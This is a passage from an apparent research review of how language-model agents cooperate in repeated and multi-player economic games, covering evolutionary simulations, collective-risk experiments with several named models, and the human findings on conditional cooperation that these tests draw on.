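Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral), and ChatGPT-4o turned them into programs. The researchers created populations of 12 players. Each player had one attitude and drew a random strategy of that kind for every match. After all pairs had played 1,000 rounds, one player, chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, replaced a random player with a copy of itself. This continued until only one attitude was left.

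*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and three styles of prompt. Starting from equal numbers of each attitude, aggressive players took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt. If payoffs had made no difference, they would have taken over in 33%. Even when 8 of the 12 players started out aggressive, they took over less often than the 67% expected by chance.

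The cooperative players achieved this success by reciprocating. Willis and colleagues observed that the cooperative and neutral strategies mostly began by cooperating and then roughly followed tit-for-tat. In the repeat study, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies cooperated in every round with each other but in only 3% of rounds with aggressive ones. The experiments therefore show that reciprocators resisted defectors when they played in pairs and the matches were long enough that a poor start mattered little.

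Much of the advantage disappeared when each move had a 10% chance of flipping. Aggressive players then took over in 14% to 40% of runs from an equal start. When they started with 8 of the 12 places, they took over in 52% to 77% of runs, a range that includes the 67% expected by chance.

Aggression can also persist once it is common. With the basic prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 1.81 points a round against each other, while its cooperative strategies averaged 1.55 against aggressive ones. A single user who switched to cooperation in an aggressive population would therefore score lower. When the model first criticised and rewrote its strategies, the same switch would have raised the user's score. Cooperative strategies then averaged 2.53 against aggressive ones, while aggressive ones averaged 2.20 against each other.

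### Larger groups

Retaliating against a specific defector is harder in a group. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a shared-resource game. Each model wrote 512 strategies per game with a "Collective" attitude and 512 with a "Selfish" one. Players saw how many others had cooperated in the last round but not who, so they couldn't withhold help from a defector without withholding it from everyone else.

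The researchers simulated 512 users. Each user chose a model and an attitude and played 20-round games in random groups of 4 or 64. Users compared payoffs in pairs and copied each other by the same rule as in Booker and colleagues' model, with β = 1 and payoffs rescaled to between 0 and 1. Occasional random changes kept every option available. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled from 0% (the lowest possible) to 100% (the highest possible).

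| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish strategies dominated all three games in groups of 64. In groups of 4, Collective strategies persisted in two of the games. Willis and colleagues attribute this to group selection, in which cooperative groups earn so much more than other groups that cooperators do well on average, even though they earn less than the defectors in mixed groups.

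In the public goods game, group selection depends on conditional cooperation. Each contribution doubles and the group shares it equally, so in a group of 4, a player who contributes 1 point gets half a point back, whoever else is in the group. If groups form at random, someone who always contributes earns less on average than someone who never does. A conditional cooperator can do better because it keeps contributing in a cooperative group and stops in an uncooperative one.

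Under a strict version of this condition, a player contributes in the first round and afterwards only if everyone else did. In a group of only such players, each earns 2 points per round, but one constant defector ends contributions after the first round. Over 20 rounds, the strict cooperators earn more on average than constant defectors once they make up about 30% of the population. In groups of 64, they must make up about 95%, because a single defector among 63 partners ends cooperation. They also lose more in the first round, because each contributor gets back only 0.03 points from their own contribution.

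The models' actual strategies were often less strict. In the public goods game, the typical Collective strategy from Claude or GPT tolerated a good many defectors, while Gemini's was closest to requiring that all three partners had cooperated. A tolerant strategy can keep cooperating despite a few free-riders, but it also lets them benefit, so neither tolerant nor strict strategies solve the problem of large groups.

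The collective-risk game comes closest to showing the harm that unconditional cooperators do. In each round, everyone got a benefit only if at least half of the group contributed, and contributions beyond that were wasted. Yet the Collective strategies contributed in 70% to 91% of the situations in which Willis and colleagues tested them. When a group has more contributors than it needs, a Selfish member can free-ride without putting the benefit at risk, so it earns more. This helps explain why Collective users did badly in this game even in groups of 4.

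The difference between small and large groups persisted when the intensity of selection changed, although stronger selection generally left fewer Collective users. Raising the number of games per generation from 4 to 16 had little effect, so Collective users in small groups don't seem to depend on a few lucky groupings.

### Competition between groups

According to the theory of super-additive cooperation, people came to cooperate with strangers because they interacted repeatedly within groups that competed with each other. Repeated interaction and competition between groups reliably sustain cooperation only when they occur together.

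In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested a version of this with two teams of three agents, all copies of the same model. In one condition, every agent played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against every other agent and aimed for the highest personal score. In the second, agents played only against the other team and aimed for the highest team score. The third combined the two, with matches within and between teams and both goals in the prompt.

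Two of the three models, Qwen3 and Phi4, cooperated most in the combined condition, both overall and in first encounters with an unknown partner. The third, Cogito, cooperated more in general and especially under team competition alone, perhaps because it understood the game less well.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears because the prompts gave agents different goals in each condition, so the extra cooperation may come from the instructions rather than the structure of the tournament. Also, no policy spread or died out, whereas the theory for humans is about selection over many generations. Still, the experiment suggests that what agents read about their teams can change how they treat strangers.

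### Whether deployed agents fit these models

Selection requires policies that differ, pass to new agents, and spread at rates that depend on how well they perform. The agents don't have to imitate anyone. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) showed this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that did arithmetic for pay and differed only in their standing instructions. When agents went bankrupt, new ones replaced them, with altered versions of the most profitable agents' instructions. None of the agents knew how the market paid.

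Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds in a market that fined wrong answers. It fell from 37% to 10% in a market that charged for the length of the output, even though wrong answers earned nothing, because cheap agents wrote less and so made more mistakes. Cooperation could also change as a side effect if, for example, users chose agents by price and keeping track of partners made an agent more expensive to run.

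The researchers built the conditions for selection into this market, and they note that others still dispute when AI systems will meet those conditions outside the laboratory. Accuracy also rose in a control without selection, from 38% to 67%. That rise wasn't statistically significant, but the way a model rewrites instructions can shift a population of agents, so a shift alone doesn't prove selection.

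Copying by payoff is a doubtful assumption for today's agents. Willis and colleagues assumed that users know roughly how well others' assistants do and copy the successful ones, and they left out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. Users may also be unable to tell whether an assistant did well by exploiting others or by being better at the job. In addition, a developer can change the policy of every copy of a model with one update, so a population can jump past a limit such as 3/8 without gradual drift.

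The assumption of random matching is also doubtful, because many agents will deal with the same firms and services repeatedly, which might help cooperators find one another. Evidence is mixed on whether this would be enough to sustain cooperation. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas on networks while their prompts evolved over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted, but its stability depended heavily on the shape of the network. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* adapted an earlier design for studying cooperation on networks and found that fixed networks did not stabilize cooperation.

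The exact thresholds therefore depend on assumptions that deployed agents may not meet, but the incentives behind them are more general. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* argues that mechanisms which align individual and group payoffs should work however agents learn. What a defector gains from partners that never retaliate also depends on payoffs, so a developer that trains agents to maximise their earnings has a reason to let them defect, even if users never copy one another.

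## How language-model agents respond to their partners

A model that cooperates in a test may do so unconditionally or only under certain conditions. To tell which, researchers have to change the partners or the stakes and see whether the model's play changes too.

Huynh and colleagues did both in 3,950 collective-risk games with five models: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. As before, six players with 40 units each have ten rounds to bring a pool to 120 units. If they fail, they lose what they have left with probability p. A fair share is 20 units, or 2 a round, and reaching the target leaves players with more on average than giving nothing only if p is above one half.

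Paying can't raise a player's own payoff when p = 0, because missing the target then costs nothing, or late in a game, when the pool has already reached 120 or can no longer get there. In these situations, neither fear of the loss nor concern for the group is a reason to pay, so a player that still pays is probably following a habit.

### Paying at every level of risk

The next table gives the average total each player paid when all six were copies of the same model. "Basic" is the original prompt, which states no goal. The "selfish" prompt tells the model to care only about its own payoff.

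| | Basic, p = 0 | Basic, p = 0.1 | Basic, p = 0.9 | Selfish, p = 0 | Selfish, p = 0.1 | Selfish, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
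| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the basic prompt, every model except Grok paid about the fair share at all ten positive risk levels. For these four, the average payment at risk levels below p = 0.5 was within 0.2 units of the average above it. Human groups playing by the same rules were far more sensitive to risk.

Four of the five models paid even when p = 0, where the choice is between a certain 20 units and a certain 40. Caution can't explain this, though it could explain paying 20 units when p = 0.1. In that case paying leaves a player with a certain 20, while paying nothing and missing the target leaves a 90% chance of 40, and a very risk-averse player might prefer the 20. The fifth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, paid nothing when p = 0 and its full share when p = 0.1.

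Similar payments led to very different results. Qwen players paid 2 units in almost all of the first nine rounds, then 95% of them paid nothing in the tenth. Their groups reached the 120-unit target in only 2 of 110 games, but all 110 would have succeeded if each player had paid the same amount in the tenth round as in the ninth. Grok's groups always succeeded, but they typically reached the target in about the seventh round, and each player then paid another 13 units that the group didn't need. Gemini's groups also always succeeded, and their players could expect to keep 20 units each, compared with 5 for Grok's.

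### Stating a selfish goal

Huynh and colleagues tested whether three features of the basic prompt caused the payments. They removed the name "climate account" for the pool, the statement that the group "must" reach its target, and both mentions that an equal split comes to 2 per round.

Deleting the two mentions of an equal split raised Qwen's average payment from about 18 units to 35 and Grok's to the full 40, so the hint had been keeping their payments down. No model's average fell noticeably. With neutral wording, Claude still paid 18.0 units at zero risk, Gemini 19.9 and Qwen 18.1.

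The "Selfish" prompt kept the neutral wording and added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". At zero risk, Claude and Gemini paid almost nothing and Qwen paid about a quarter of what it had under the neutral prompt, while Grok hardly changed. At p = 0.1, Claude and Gemini still paid their full share. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low payment at low risk to the fair share at high risk. The researchers tested only one wording of the goal, and only in self-play. They didn't test a prompt that asked for the best group result, so some of the effect might have come from stating any clear goal.

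The models' play also differed from their answers to questions. In separate calls during some games, the researchers asked one player whether paying 2 every round and reaching the target earns more on average than paying nothing and missing it. Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84%. Early in the games with p = 0.1, these three nearly always answered that paying nothing earns more. Yet the same players paid an average of 20.1 units in those games, compared with 20.3 in games with p = 0.9.

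This gap doesn't prove that the models ignored something they knew. The question describes two plans and what the group achieves under each, but a player choosing a move has to guess what the others will do. A very cautious player could also answer correctly and still pay. The payments at zero risk are better evidence of a habit, because caution can't explain them.

### One model among scripted partners

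The researchers ran 1,000 games in which one copy of a model played in a group with five scripted players. The scripted players always paid 0, always paid 2, always paid 4, or copied the group's average, which in practice meant paying 2 every round. The prompt listed everyone's past payments but didn't mention the scripts.

The models played optimally only where their usual payment happened to be a best response. In 700 of these games, the best response was to pay nothing, but every model paid something in every game. Paying nothing is best when the partners pay 0, because one player can't reach the target alone, and when they pay 4, because they reach it without help. It is also best with fair-share partners when p is below one half. In the other 300 games, paying exactly 20 was a best response, and the models did so in 186.

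The next table compares the models' average payments with what some simple policies would pay. Each policy produces a different pattern across the three columns, so the pattern could in principle show which policy a model follows.

| | Partners always pay 0 | Partners always pay 2 | Partners always pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Policy:* fair share, whatever happens | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| *Policy:* start with 2, then copy the partners | 2 | 20 | 38 |
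| *Policy:* fair share until paying can't matter | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| *Policy:* highest own payoff, p = 0.9 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 |

None of the models reciprocated by matching what its partners contributed. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed less with free-riders than with fair-sharers, as a reciprocator would, but they also contributed less with generous partners. Gemini contributed close to its share until the outcome was certain. Claude and GPT-5.6 Luna gave up on free-riders sooner, and GPT-5.6 Luna quickly left generous partners to make the contributions. Qwen contributed most when its partners contributed nothing, which is the opposite of reciprocating.

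A player that doesn't know its partners might reasonably pay in the early rounds to find out how they respond. It no longer has that reason once no payment can change the outcome, which in these games is usually after the sixth round. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna almost entirely stopped paying at that point. Qwen paid an average of 12 more units with free-riders and 8 more with generous partners, while Grok paid 11 more and 16 more, respectively. Some of these late payments may be due to arithmetic mistakes, because the prompt didn't show the running total.

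For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in payments across these three conditions, and the level of risk explained almost none. So most of these models respond to their partners, but their payments seem to depend more on whether the money is still needed than on whether the others have paid. A group of such models has little protection against free-riders, since a member that pays less leaves more for the others to pay until the target is out of reach.

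### Mixed groups

In another 1,500 games, Huynh and colleagues combined two models in each group. Several models took advantage of Grok's overpayment by paying less. GPT-5.6 Luna paid 10.5 units alongside five Grok players, compared with 19.1 alongside five players of another model. Gemini paid 14.6 and Claude 16.1, mostly because they stopped once the pool reached 120. Qwen's payments didn't fall. The reductions resemble the compensation that some theoretical models predict when adaptive players join artificial agents.

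Grok's generosity helped some groups reach the target, but at a large loss to Grok. At these risk levels, groups of six Qwen players never reached the target, while groups of five Qwen players and one Grok player reached it in 25 of 30 games. In groups that combined Grok with GPT-5.6 Luna, each GPT-5.6 Luna player kept an expected 14.5 units more than each Grok player.

Groups whose players each contributed exactly their fair share had no such margin. If everyone contributes 2 units for nine rounds, the pool holds 108 and still needs 12 from the last round. At that point, Qwen contributed nothing 92% of the time and Gemini 0.1% of the time. Six Gemini players always reached the target, but five Gemini players with one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Five Claude players with one Qwen player reached it in all 30, because Claude players tend to contribute slightly more than their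 share, which made up for Qwen's shortfall.

Of the 323 mixed groups that contained Qwen and failed, 92% would have succeeded if every 0 that Qwen contributed in the last round had been a 2. This calculation keeps the other players' recorded moves unchanged. It suggests that widespread selfishness had little to do with many of these failures, which a small surplus in the pool would have prevented.

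### Selection in populations of 6 and 30

The researchers then used the payoffs from these games to simulate selection among the five models. Agents copied those with higher payoffs, using the same rule as in Booker and colleagues' model, and each game still had six players. In a population of 6, selection favoured Qwen. In a population of 30, it favoured Gemini at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9.

A simplified example with p = 0.9 shows why. Suppose one Qwen agent joins five Gemini agents and skips the last payment, so the pool ends at 118. Each agent then has a 10% chance of keeping its money. Qwen's expected earnings are 2.2 units, and each Gemini agent's are 2.0. Six Gemini agents would have kept 20 each, but in a population of 6 there is no such group left to compare with. Qwen earns slightly more than the others, so it spreads even though it has lowered everyone's expected earnings.

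In a population of 30 with one Qwen agent, a Gemini agent has a 17% chance of being in a group with it. Otherwise, it plays in an all-Gemini group and keeps 20 units. Gemini agents therefore average 16.9 units, while Qwen still gets 2.2, because its presence makes every group it joins do badly. Even in a population of 7, Gemini agents would average 5.0, which agrees with the researchers' finding that the winner already changes at seven or eight agents.

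At p = 0.1, missing the target matters so little that Qwen wins in both populations. Selection in the population of 6 also made groups less successful at p = 0.9, where groups made up of a model chosen by selection reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups made up of a model picked at random.

Larger groups made cooperation harder in Willis and colleagues' simulations, but here the groups stayed the same size and only the population grew. A developer that ranks agents only against their own teammates may therefore favour an agent that makes its team fail. The winning model is less certain than the reason for the switch, because the winner changed under weak selection and when the researchers left out some models.

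### Repeated games with one partner

Reciprocity is easier in two-player games because a player can punish its partner without punishing anyone else. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) tested an early generation of models in 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against opponents that moved at random and differed in how often they defected. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rarely retaliated when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time, whereas Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated. None of the three tended to defect first. Random opponents don't react to the model's moves, so these games show how a model responds to defection but not whether it can bring a partner back to cooperation.

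Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that GPT-4's cooperation was strictly conditional in a prisoner's dilemma that players knew would last ten rounds. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected, while a lone defector got 10 and its partner 0. GPT-4 cooperated throughout with a partner that always cooperated. If the partner defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 never cooperated again, as in the strategy called grim trigger.

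By retaliating, GPT-4 earned 90 points and its partner earned 10. If GPT-4 had forgiven the defection at once, it would have earned 72 and its partner 82, so retaliation gained it 18 points but lowered the pair's total by 54. The result held when the researchers changed the wording, labels and cover story, but it depended on what the prompt said about the partner. GPT-4 cooperated again when told that other players sometimes make mistakes, but defected in every round when told that this partner would defect exactly once.

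GPT-4 didn't play differently in the last round or when the researchers varied the probability that the game would continue. Its reciprocity therefore didn't come from weighing future rewards, which is what makes tit-for-tat worthwhile. It also failed to act on correct predictions, much like the models that answered the payoff question correctly but played the same anyway. In a coordination game against a partner that alternated between two options, GPT-4 predicted the alternation from the fifth round but kept choosing the option it preferred. It began to alternate when the prompt asked it to predict the partner's move before each of its own.

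*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested conditionality more directly with five small open models. Each played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against generous and extortionate versions of the zero-determinant strategies described earlier. Qwen3-8B cooperated with the generous partners 53 percentage points more often than with the extortionate ones, a small DeepSeek-R1 model 33 points more often, and Olmo-3-7B-Think only 2. These three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The two ordinary chat models cooperated with the generous partners 3 points less often on average. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, cooperated more often after its partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

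In its written reasoning, Qwen3-8B often calculated the expected payoff of a single round and chose to defect. Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the best total. The difference for Qwen3-8B rose from 53 points to 80, mainly because it kept cooperating with generous partners. The same reminder did not make the chat model they tested more discriminating. At least for this reasoning model, part of the failure to cooperate came from considering only one round at a time.

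### Reasoning models in a public goods game

Reasoning has also been associated with less cooperation. In Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues' *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), seven copies of a model, prompted without a goal, played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent first joined one of two groups, only one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and split them equally among its members. If all seven agents joined the same group, an agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

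The four chat models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B) contributed between 14 and 19 tokens on average, and always more than 5. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5 or fewer 69% of the time, and o1-preview 51% of the time. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, though nobody had told it to do that.

The pattern is less clear in o3-mini, a later reasoning model tested at three levels of reasoning effort. At low and medium effort, it mostly contributed around 10 tokens regardless of what happened, and it rarely or never free-rode. At high effort, it switched between cooperation and defection and contributed 5 or fewer tokens 30% of the time. It contributed more than twice as much as o1-mini at this setting, but earned only about 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 that agents get if nobody contributes. Only punishment can push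 the average below 40 in this game, so its agents must have lost more by punishing each other than they gained by contributing.

All the reasoning models in this comparison came from one company, and o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini each had only one run. The finding is about models from 2024 and early 2025 and may not apply to later ones. It also doesn't contradict Jung and colleagues, because a model that calculates payoffs may reciprocate when one partner can reward it for doing so and free-ride when six others share whatever it gives.

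### Why some tests find defection and others cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models almost always defect in single-round dilemmas. This seems to conflict with results in which models contributed their share even when the risk was zero. The studies differ in what the prompt asked for and in whether a player could benefit from cooperating.

| Test | Goal in the prompt | Can cooperating pay off for the player? | Result |
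|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues, single rounds | Maximise own points | No | Newer models almost always defected |
| Huynh and colleagues, p = 0 | None | No | Four of five models paid |
| Huynh and colleagues, p = 0 | Own payoff only | No | Only Grok still paid a full share |
| Huynh and colleagues, p = 0.9 | Own payoff only | Yes, if the others pay | Four of five models paid a full share or more |
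| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | None | Only through rewards and punishments | Chat models contributed, o1 models often free-rode |
| Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 | None | Yes, if the partner reciprocates | Cooperated until the partner defected |

The zero-risk games are the best link between the two findings. Paying in these games is as bad for the player as cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma, so the comparison holds the incentive roughly constant while the goal changes. Claude and Gemini paid in full when they had no stated goal and almost stopped paying when given a selfish one. The selfish goal had little effect on them when paying could prevent a loss, even at a risk of 10%. These two models therefore defected only when they had a selfish goal and paying was obviously pointless.

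Other models don't fit this account. GPT-5.6 Luna stopped paying at zero risk and o1-mini free-rode, both without any instruction. Grok kept paying despite the instruction, and GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of Tewolde and colleagues' games even though its prompt told it to maximise its points. The model matters as well as the prompt, but we can't tell how much each contributes by comparing these studies, because they used different games, prompts and models.

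A developer therefore can't describe a model as simply cooperative or selfish based on one such test. A model that contributes its share by default may stop when a customer's prompt tells it to put the customer's profit first, and one that defects in a single round may cooperate when it will meet the same partner again.

### What self-play leaves out

Two models that always cooperate in self-play can still follow different policies, because neither meets a defector. In Akata and colleagues' experiments, two copies of GPT-4 cooperated with each other for all ten rounds, and so did two copies of Llama 2. But against a partner that always defected, GPT-4 cooperated once and then stopped, while Llama 2 cooperated in all ten rounds and scored 0. GPT-4 was a conditional cooperator and Llama 2 an unconditional one.

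Failure in self-play is just as hard to interpret. Qwen's groups almost never reached their target, yet its players contributed about 18 of the 20 units they owed. When o1-mini's contributions fell over the rounds, its agents may have been reacting to each other's low contributions, or each may have been moving towards zero by itself, and the two can't be told apart when all seven players are copies of the same model.

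A better test changes only the partners and keeps the game's rules and the prompt fixed. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a partner that always defects separates unconditional cooperators from conditional ones. A partner that defects once and then cooperates separates grim trigger from more forgiving strategies. A partner that always cooperates separates reciprocators, which will cooperate with it, from agents that only maximize their own points, which will exploit it.

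Full cooperation earns the most against both the generous and the extortionate strategies in Jung and colleagues' test, except at the end of the game. An unconditional cooperator and an agent that perfectly calculates its own payoff would therefore both cooperate with either kind of partner. Adding a partner that never retaliates would distinguish the two agents.

Tests should also vary what is at stake and include situations where cooperating can't help anyone. If every game had carried some risk, the steady payments by Claude and Gemini could have been mistaken for caution. Qwen's payments could have been mistaken for an attempt to encourage its partners if it hadn't also paid after the outcome was certain.

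A test result applies to a particular combination of model and prompt. When Huynh and colleagues reworded the rules without changing them, Grok's average payment fell from 35.1 units to 20.6 in one version. The share of Qwen players that skipped the last payment ranged from 41% to 100% across prompts. A developer would therefore need to repeat the test with the wording its agents will receive. A model that passes with every scripted partner may still respond differently to a partner the test left out.

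## Human findings on cooperation and how far they apply to AI agents

The games in these tests come from experiments that economists and psychologists have run with people for decades. Some findings would hold for any players, because they follow from the payoffs and a simple rule for responding to others. Other findings depend on feelings and habits that an AI agent may not have.

### How people respond to what others give

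In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) had 44 students in Zurich play a single round of the public goods game in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to every member. Contributing a token therefore cost the giver 0.6 tokens and raised the group's total by 0.6.

The students chose a contribution and also filled in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. In each group, a die roll picked one member whose contribution was taken from the table, while the other three gave the amounts they had chosen. Any table entry could therefore cost a student real money. Because there was only one round, nobody could gain by encouraging others to give later.

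Half of the students, 22 in all, were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Another 13 wrote zero in every row of the table, and six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less. Only one student cooperated unconditionally, offering one token in every row. The conditional cooperators also favoured themselves. Only four matched the others exactly, and just 12% of the entries in the group's tables were higher than what the others gave.

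These shares depend on the payoffs. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, people responded to a partner's first move in eight versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Few of them matched the partner's move in all eight. Conditional cooperation was more common when defecting added less to the person's own payoff or took more from the partner's. So the 50% that Fischbacher and colleagues found comes from one game, and a different return on contributions could produce a different share.

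### Why contributions decline

When groups play the public goods game repeatedly, contributions usually start fairly high and then fall. To find out why, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, had 140 participants fill in the same kind of table and play ten rounds, with new groups each time. In each round, participants guessed what the others would give and earned a little extra for accuracy. Average contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell in all six sessions.

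The researchers then simulated the ten rounds. When the simulated players gave exactly what they expected from the others, contributions held steady. When the players also followed the participants' tables, contributions fell about as fast as in the experiment. Contributions still fell when every simulated player had the same average table, so free-riders, who made up 23% of the participants, sped up the decline but weren't necessary for it.

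If each of the four members gives 80% of what the other three gave on average in the previous round, the group's total shrinks by a fifth every round, however the first contributions were divided. If all four start with 20 tokens, each gives 16 in the second round, 12.8 in the third and 2.7 in the tenth. The members end up contributing almost as little as four free-riders would, although none of them refuses to contribute.

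Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that cooperation needs further support, such as communication or punishment. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had tested punishment in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). After each round, group members saw what each of the others had contributed and could pay to reduce the others' income. Contributions no longer collapsed, even when participants got new partners every round, and they came close to the maximum in groups that stayed together.

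A large enough fine gives any player that cares about its own payoff a reason to contribute. Withholding a token saves 0.6 tokens, so a member that gives nothing saves 12 and ends up worse off if the others fine it more than that. But fining also costs the punisher tokens, so a player that cared only about its own payoff would leave the punishing to others, which is called second-order free-riding, especially when the groups change every round. The threat of fines worked because enough people punished despite the cost.

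### A member who always gives

Suppose now that one of the four always gives 20 tokens, while the other three still give 80% of what their partners gave on average. Each of the three has one partner who gives 20 and two who give the same as it does. If that amount is x, it settles where

x = 0.8 × (20 + 2x)/3,

which is about 11.4 tokens. The members then contribute 54.3 tokens in total, and each receives 21.7 back. The constant giver has kept nothing, so it earns 21.7, compared with 20 if everyone gave nothing. The other three earn 30.3 each.

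So the constant giver comes out slightly ahead, though well behind its partners. This result depends on how closely the others match what it gives. The average table in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment amounts to giving 0.96 tokens plus 42.5% of what the others give, a much weaker response than 80%. In the ten rounds of play, however, participants followed their expectations more closely than their tables implied. Combined with the average table, the researchers' estimates imply that people gave about 77% of what they expected from others, minus a quarter of a token. The next table applies each of these responses to a group that stays together.

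| How the other three respond | What each of them gives | Constant giver earns | Each of the others earns | Everyone earns without a constant giver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match 80% | 11.4 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 20.0 |
| As in the ten rounds | 10.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| As in the average table | 5.3 | 14.3 | 29.1 | 21.0 |
| Give nothing | 0 | 8.0 | 28.0 | 20.0 |

The group's total is higher with a constant giver in every row, because each contributed token adds 0.6 to it. Whether the giver also gains depends on the others' matching rate and on r, the return that each member gets per token. In a group of four, the giver does at least as well as if nobody gave anything when the matching rate is at least

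3(1 − r)/(2 + r).

With a return of 0.4, the others must match at least 75%. The requirement rises to 91% when the return is 0.3 and falls to 38% when it is two thirds. An unconditional cooperator therefore recovers its contribution much more easily in some games than in others, even if its partners behave the same way.

### Experiments with consistent contributors

Weber and Murnighan (2008), in *Suckers or Saviors?*, looked for people who always contributed in groups of four. They first used data from an earlier experiment with a return of two thirds, in which participants contributed all or nothing in each of six rounds. In 9 of the 35 groups, at least one member contributed every time. The other members of those groups contributed an average of 1.96 times in the last four rounds, compared with 1.34 times for members of groups without a consistent contributor. The consistent contributors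 earned $7.45 on average, while members of groups without one earned $5.93.

This comparison doesn't show that the consistent contributors caused the difference. A conditional cooperator whose partners happen to cooperate will also contribute in every round, so the data don't show who would have contributed regardless. A second dataset, from ten-round games, had the same weakness but allowed a comparison of returns. With a return of 0.75, 13 of 40 participants contributed something in every round, and their partners gave larger amounts. With a return of 0.30, only 6 of 68 did so, and their presence had no effect on how much the others gave. Many of these people would be better described as responding to the payoffs than as cooperating unconditionally.

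Weber and Murnighan then ran two experiments of their own in which an accomplice contributed in all 20 rounds. In the first, the accomplice's partners contributed in an average of 9.5 of the last 16 rounds, compared with 6.95 for members of control groups. In the last five rounds, when there was little future cooperation left to protect, partners contributed 65% of the time and control group members 36%. The accomplice earned 2,315 points, not significantly more than the control average of 2,195. The payoff rule implies that the partners earned about 2,760 each.

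The effect looks larger than it was because the researchers left control groups with a consistent contributor out of their main comparisons. In the first experiment, they excluded a control group in which one student had contributed in the first 18 rounds. Including it would raise the control average from 6.95 to about 8.4. In the second experiment, five of the nine control groups contained a consistent contributor, and the researchers compared the accomplice's groups mainly with the other four. Across all nine control groups, members contributed in about 9 of the last 16 rounds, compared with about 11 for the accomplice's partners. Adding a consistent contributor to a random group therefore seems to have produced one or two extra contributions per partner over 16 rounds. The group still gained, and there is no sign that the partners exploited the contributor more as the end approached.

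Weber and Murnighan recount that in prisoner's dilemma experiments with pairs in the 1960s, by contrast, participants often took advantage of a partner who cooperated unconditionally, and some switched to constant defection once they realised the partner would never retaliate. Weber and Murnighan think larger groups are different because it is unclear whom to copy or punish, and one steady contributor suggests that contributing is the norm. Across their two experiments, participants grouped with a steady contributor did report stronger cooperative norms. But the researchers asked about norms after the game, so the answers may partly reflect what participants had already done.

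The accomplice's partners also mostly failed to notice its influence. When it posed as a part-time secretary, all of them ranked it as the member who had influenced them least, even though they contributed more than twice as often as members of the four control groups without a consistent contributor. An agent that cooperates steadily may therefore help a group without getting credit, which matters if users decide which agents to keep based on their impressions.

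### How people treat cooperative programs

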